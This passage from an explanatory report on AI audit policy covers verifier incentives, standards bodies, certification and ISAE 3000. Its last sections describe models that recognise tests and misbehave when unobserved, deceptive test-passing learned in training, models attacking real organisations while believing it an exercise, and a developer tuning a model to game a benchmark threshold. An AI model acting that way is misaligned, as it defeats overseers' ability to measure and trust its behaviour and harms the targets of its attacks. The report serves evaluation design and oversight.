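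Scholl's argument depends heavily on timing. An agency lost business immediately if it was strict, while the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten its survival. Suppose a lenient AI verifier earns an extra $2 million a year for ten years, then faces a 20 percent chance that a disaster exposes its poor work and destroys the firm, which is worth $40 million. Leniency brings in $20 million and has an expected cost of $8 million. A fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter leniency, and the firm couldn't pay it.

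Frequent inspection reduces an auditor's incentive to be lenient much more than a larger fine does. If an inspector has a 25 percent chance each year of catching lenient work and withdrawing a licence worth $40 million, the auditor's expected cost in the first year is $10 million, compared with a gain of $2 million. But the inspector must be able to recognise poor work before it causes a disaster, and AI evaluation has few agreed standards for doing so.

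Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict verifiers. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because they could lose it in a fire. But some companies that buy AI might prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since other people would bear much of the harm if it failed.

Financial auditing gives some support to both sides. Arthur Andersen's clients left it after Enron, so a bad reputation can destroy an auditor. But Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Scholl also notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. The field of AI evaluation is even smaller, so a regulator might hesitate to remove one of the few organisations able to test a new model for biological risks.

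The comparison applies less well to SB 813 than to the full proposal. Developers in California don't need a certificate to release a model, and an audit doesn't guarantee them protection in court, so they have less to gain from finding a lenient IVO. They also have less reason to hire any IVO. If lawmakers make the certificate more valuable, for example by making it a full legal defence, Scholl's objection will become much stronger.

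### Random assignment, pooled payment and stronger penalties

The most direct way to stop a developer from shopping for a lenient verifier is to have someone else choose the verifier. Scholl notes that reformers proposed random assignment for rating agencies, but argues that this would also destroy the competition meant to improve verifiers. A firm that gets the same share of the work whatever it does has little reason to invent a better test.

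A regulator could keep some competition by giving more work to verifiers that do well on tests using models with planted flaws. Suppose three verifiers find 90, 70 and 50 percent of the flaws and have the same low false-positive rate. If a lottery weighted by their detection rates assigned the work, they would get about 43, 33 and 24 percent of it. They would then compete on accuracy instead of pleasing developers, although they might also learn to find planted flaws better than natural ones.

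Caroline Siegel-Singh, who makes the same comparison with bond ratings, wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed this idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A pooled fund has the same weakness as the common fund for assessments, because developers could still pick a lenient verifier or keep a strict one out. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind California's auditor register, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to "let us back in". Random assignment would also ease this pressure if developers had to admit whichever verifier the lottery selected.

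Another remedy would let verifiers penalize developers. In a related proposal by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer without ending their relationship. According to Scholl, Fathom's version lacks such penalties, so a verifier's main threat is to withhold the certificate and lose the client. The power to impose penalties would make a strict verifier more effective, but it wouldn't give a lenient one any reason to use it.

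### Whether legal duties lead to minimum compliance

Even with honest, randomly assigned auditors, companies might do only the minimum the law requires, as Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns. He adds that this can make it harder for assessors to get the support they need for deeper changes in a company. Staff who see the audit as paperwork may answer the auditor's questions without volunteering what worries them.

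Local Law 144 fits this description well. Linden can comply by buying one calculation a year and posting it, without changing anything. But voluntary audits can be superficial too. Bauer-Kahan worries that AI companies will test their models only to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. Researchers would probably not have had 116 hiring audits to criticise without the New York law.

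If most companies will do only what the law demands, lawmakers should choose demands that are hard to meet without doing useful work, even if they can't make a reluctant company care about the results. New York could require auditors to publish the quarterly counts behind each ratio and the number of applicants with missing data. This would take little extra effort and would expose both of Linden's misleading ratios. Illinois could require auditors to rerun a random sample of the developer's safety tests and attach the output.

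## Who should write and revise the rules for AI auditors

The laws in Illinois and California require AI auditors to follow accepted standards but don't contain any, so somebody else has to write and update them. Researchers and auditors have suggested giving this job to a permanent board, a European taskforce, a self-governing profession, or the accountants who already write rules for checking claims that aren't in company accounts.

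### A permanent standards board

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent body to write and revise rules for AI audits. Manheim and colleagues argue that a standard written today probably won't be good enough in a year. Within about a year of its release, ChatGPT had a new underlying model and could read and create images. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers' internal audits had not tested for this ability because people assumed that a model that only wrote text couldn't have it.

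The board would also address the growing number of overlapping standards. At present, nobody has the authority to declare an old one obsolete.

Under the proposal, auditors would examine the finished model, its training data, the company's management and its employees' attitudes to safety. They would also report dangerous faults that the developer had already fixed. Suppose an auditor finds that a model built by Corran, the hypothetical developer, gives out instructions for a weapon. Corran retrains the model, and it passes the next test. If the report covers only that second test, readers won't learn that Corran's own checks missed the fault.

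The PCAOB is a closer model for the board Manheim and colleagues propose than the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the comparison they use. The PCAOB writes rules for auditors, while the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes rules for companies' accounts. AI needs both kinds of rule, since an auditor who knows how to document a test still needs a definition of "safe enough" to compare the result with.

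The proposal leaves open who would fund and govern the board, and whether it would accredit auditors or only publish standards. Manheim and colleagues want developers, auditors, regulators and international agencies to settle these questions together. But developers have the most money and staff to spend on such negotiations. Manheim and colleagues reply that an open process would let regulators and the public push for terms that a single auditor can't get from a client, such as publishing confidentiality agreements. This would help, but they accept that a board wouldn't by itself prevent industry from capturing the rules. A board's independence also depends on who can dismiss its members, as the SEC showed when it removed most of the PCAOB's members.

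### A European taskforce that reviews evaluators' work

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) propose giving more power to a smaller group, a taskforce for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models within the institutions created by the EU's AI Act. The taskforce would update its standards regularly, perhaps every twelve months or after an alert. It would also approve outside evaluators, periodically check that they were still fit for the work, and audit evaluation methods and results before and after a model's release.

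The standards would aim for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all of which the EU's code of practice also requires. They would also aim for portability, which means that other organisations can easily run an evaluation on their own equipment. Portability would make it much cheaper to check a developer's claim by repeating the test.

The taskforce could belong to either the AI Act's scientific panel or its advisory forum. Panel members must be independent of AI companies, whereas the forum can include industry experts. The panel would better protect the taskforce from developers' influence, but would exclude many of the people who know most about testing advanced models.

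This proposal's one large advantage over the others is that it clearly assigns someone to read evaluators' finished work. The studies of PCAOB inspections suggest that reviewing finished work reduces errors more than written standards alone do.

Paskov and colleagues list several ways the taskforce could fail. It might pay too little to attract good people, or move too slowly because members have to reach consensus. Extra paperwork could keep new evaluators out of the field. The standards could also create a false sense of security, particularly since it would be hard to tell whether they worked. The paper suggests competitive salaries and the freedom to design new procedures, which would help with recruitment and speed but not with false security. Testing approved evaluators on models with planted flaws would address false security more directly. A separate organisation should run those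 tests, because the taskforce would have little reason to look for errors that its own rules had caused.

### A profession with its own training and certificates

Doctors and lawyers have professional bodies that train new members, certify them and enforce a code of conduct. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) planned to do much the same for AI auditors when it launched in December 2023, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). One of its principles was that auditors should answer to the public or a regulator and have no financial ties to the companies they examine. Taken literally, this would rule out the usual arrangement, in which the company being audited pays the auditor.

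Certificates could help clients recognise competent auditors. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance, which includes auditing. Nearly all thought some form of certification or accreditation would help. They also broadly agreed that the work requires technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, and that a team is more likely than one person to have all three.

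They disagreed on who should issue the certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. Several organisations already certify AI auditors. The IAAA describes itself in Civic Tech Field Guide's *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)* as the only global professional body for algorithmic auditors, but the audit firm BABL AI and the nonprofit ForHumanity also issue certificates. Clients who can't judge an auditor's work probably can't tell whether a certificate is reliable.

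The people who set the requirements would gain considerable power over their competitors. A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025) records that AI auditors and other experts met in Seville in June 2025 and agreed that their field lacked common definitions, methods and qualifications. They planned to write and test "minimum viable audit" frameworks for different uses of AI. A vice-president of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, leads the group that wrote the IAAA's account of what auditors should know. It is hard to see who else could write it in such a small field, but the potential conflict of interest is a good reason to have a government or national accreditation body oversee the scheme, as many of the interviewees wanted.

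Certificates can also go out of date quickly. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, an auditor certified to test chatbots would have to relearn most of the work to test agents. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for different skills, renewed periodically, and mention that toxicologists recertify every five years. Five years is too long for AI auditors, since the benchmark SWE-bench Verified became nearly useless less than two years after its release. Experienced auditors may not bother to get certified, in which case a certificate would mostly show that its holder is new to the field.

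An exam in which candidates look for flaws planted in models would be more informative than a course, because it tests whether they can do the work. Examiners could also replace the models each year without rewriting the whole syllabus.

In September 2025 the British government announced an £11 million fund for AI assurance and convened a group to prepare a code of ethics and a skills framework, as Brown (2026) notes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*.

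### An existing accounting standard with new criteria

Shea Brown of BABL AI, who helped launch the IAAA, thinks AI auditors are spending too much effort on questions that accountants have already answered. ISAE 3000, the international standard for independent checks on anything other than past financial information, covers independence, competence, evidence and the form of the report.

Suppose Corran claims that its model can break into no more than five of fifty practice websites, with ten attempts at each. Corran is responsible for the model, an evaluator runs the test, a regulator commissions the audit, and Corran's customers rely on the report. The auditor judges whether the evidence supports the claim. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the evidence supports it. For limited assurance, the auditor reports only whether they found anything to suggest that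 the claim is materially wrong. Customers are less likely to mistake a brief review for a full audit if they know which kind of assurance the report gives.

ISAE 3000 also requires the criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The claim "Our model is safe" is too vague to audit. An auditor could also reject a claim based on one attempt per website as irrelevant to real attackers. The Illinois law gives no clear grounds for doing so.

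The EU has already used this approach in its Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000. Brown thinks the framework worked well for checking whether platforms had followed their procedures. But auditors had few criteria for judging how the platforms' algorithms behaved, so each audit firm wrote its own.

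This proposal would divide power between the international body behind ISAE 3000 and whoever writes the new AI criteria. Large accounting firms would benefit. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues complained that the Digital Services Act had in effect handed its audit market to the four biggest firms. Brown has a commercial interest too, because BABL AI performs audits under ISAE 3000 and lobbied the Commission to adopt this approach.

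The main objection is that ISAE 3000 leaves the hardest work undone. Brown had already worked with Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) on how far financial auditing methods apply to AI. He identifies three gaps: the missing criteria, uncertainty about how to handle outputs that vary from run to run, and a shortage of people trained in both auditing and AI. He replies that environmental and cybersecurity auditors faced similar gaps and filled them without a new framework.

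This is a good argument for borrowing the rules on reports and evidence, but it probably overstates how much of the problem accountants have solved. Most of the known errors in AI evaluations came from faulty tests. Before anyone noticed the faults in SWE-bench Verified, an auditor could have followed ISAE 3000 carefully and endorsed a misleading score.

Legislators could combine these proposals by adopting ISAE 3000 for the form of an audit, having a board write the technical criteria, leaving training to professional bodies and appointing a separate inspector to read finished work. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Outsider Oversight* that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms, and that the design of the surrounding institutions needs sustained attention. Virginia's legislature asked a commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework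 for independent verifiers was feasible.

### Whether standards go out of date too quickly

A general argument against written procedures, whoever writes them, is that methods change faster than standards, people follow the letter of a rule instead of its purpose, and auditors stop using their judgement once they have a checklist.

The first of these is clearly true of particular tests. If a standards body had required SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when OpenAI recommended it, and reviewed its rules once a year, evaluators would have had to keep using the test for about seven months after OpenAI withdrew that recommendation.

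Rules about records go out of date much more slowly than rules about specific tests. A rule to keep a transcript of every run is as useful for an AI agent as it was for an early chatbot. A standards body could therefore put lasting rules in the main text and list approved tests, numbers of attempts and settings in an annex that expires after six months. Manheim and colleagues similarly favour broad principles with adaptable rules underneath, and cite research which found that auditors do better work under principles than under detailed rules.

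Broad principles can be too vague to apply consistently. Some people interviewed for *Going pro?* found ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, so general that two auditors in the same industry could interpret it differently. An annex with an expiry date gives auditors specific guidance, provided somebody has the time and money to renew it.

### Rules as targets and checklists as substitutes for judgement

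Power (1999) gives the best-known version of the other two objections in *The Audit Society*. Since the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America has spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, which Power attributes to political demands for accountability and control. Power warns that organisations may produce records for the auditor that have little to do with their real work. They may also change the work so that it scores well. Auditors can end up checking an organisation's system of controls instead of what it actually does.

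One AI auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of ISO/IEC 42001's criteria with either very little work or an enormous amount. The auditor said that a gap this wide made the standard "not really useful".

Numerical limits are particularly easy to turn into targets. Suppose a regulator bars the release of any model that breaks into more than 20 percent of a set of practice websites, and Corran's model scores 30 percent. Corran could train the model to fail on sites like those until it scored 19 percent, without much reducing its ability to attack real ones.

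Auditors can meet a rule about their own work without serving its purpose. Suppose an evaluation produces 1,000 transcripts, and the model cheated in 50 of the longest. Under a rule to read at least 100, a hurried auditor might read the 100 shortest and find nothing. If software chose the 100 at random, the chance of missing all 50 would be less than 1 percent. So auditors can treat a rule as a target without doing much harm, as long as meeting it requires useful work.

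The worry about judgement is most serious when auditors have little time. A form with 40 questions that take 15 minutes each uses ten hours, about 16 percent of the time two people have in four working days. Auditors will also give priority to filling in the form if they expect blame for an empty box but not for a poor decision.

But checklists do not always have this effect. The one Zhu and colleagues used on CVE-Bench led them to examine suspicious results and repair the test. Power himself later argued, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even strengthen them. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) responds to critics who asked how the effects described in his book persist and change, and suggests studying how audit trails form inside organisations. Nobody seems to have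 studied this for AI evaluators, so it is still unclear how much their checklists displace judgement.

### Requiring reasons for departures

A standards body can reduce all three problems by letting evaluators depart from a rule if they record why. Paskov and colleagues take this approach to reproducibility. They accept that it won't suit every evaluation, but want evaluators who leave it out to justify that carefully.

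Suppose a standard requires ten attempts per website. An evaluator is testing a site that locks out visitors after three failed logins, so it allows only three attempts. It records the reason, who approved the change and how the change might affect the score. A reviewer can then disagree with a specific decision instead of having to guess why the number is three.

Departures would also show the standards body which rules have become outdated. If 30 of 40 evaluators depart from the same rule for the same reason, the body can change that rule without waiting for its annual review.

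Evaluators could give "lack of time" as their reason for skipping every rule they found inconvenient, so somebody has to read the reasons and reject bad ones. A cautious evaluator might also follow an unsuitable rule because that requires no explanation. To counter this, the standard could have every evaluator name the rule that least suited the evaluation and say what difference it made.

Some rules should allow no exceptions. No explanation should excuse an evaluator from keeping transcripts, or from getting permission before an AI agent attacks someone's system.

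### Models that recognise a test

Even a flexible, up-to-date standard can't guarantee that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Researchers reported in 2025 that leading models could tell test conversations from ordinary ones much better than chance. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators also reported that some models wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test. Such a remark doesn't prove that the suspicion changed the model's behavior. Experiments provide better evidence that it can, because some models misbehaved more often after researchers weakened their internal signs of suspicion.

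Groves and colleagues mention Volkswagen in a discussion of companies that check their own products. Its diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions under test conditions, so a laboratory could have followed every step of the official test and still got the wrong answer. Volkswagen installed its software deliberately, but a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Manheim and colleagues warn that developers who repeatedly test a model against simple audits during training could teach it to pass by deception. They did not test this theoretical argument.

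If a model can detect tests, an evaluation can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it classifies as real, and never when it detects a test. An evaluator runs 1,000 tests, and the model detects 800 of them. It misbehaves in 20 of the other 200, so the evaluator reports a rate of 2 percent, a fifth of the rate in real use.

The evaluator could exclude the runs in which the model mentions a test. But if the model mentions it in only half of the 800, 600 runs remain, and the rate rises only to 3.3 percent. A rule requiring evaluators to count these remarks and report both rates is easy to follow and worth having, but it corrects only a small part of the error.

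Believing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, models attacked real organisations while mostly treating them as part of an exercise. An evaluator therefore can't assume the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured rate.

Evaluators could check how realistic a test is before relying on it. They could mix 100 test conversations with 100 real ones, remove identifying details, and ask people and several models to sort them into test and real. If the sorters are right 95 percent of the time, the tested model can probably recognise the test too. If they do no better than chance, that is encouraging, but the tested model might still notice something they missed.

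Developers should have to keep the auditor's tests out of training and tell evaluators whether they trained the model on similar tests. Manheim and colleagues also suggest auditing a version of the model without its safety training. SecureBio already asks for such a version, but evaluators still have to test the version people will use.

Outside engineers helped to expose Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare test results with records of ordinary use after release, while protecting users' privacy. This would work well for frequent misbehaviour but much less well for a rare and catastrophic failure, because the first record might come too late. A standard can at least stop evaluators from claiming too much about such failures. In the example above, the evaluator would have to report that the model misbehaved in 2 percent of tests, that it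 said it suspected a test in 400 of the 1,000 runs, and that its behaviour in real use could be considerably worse.
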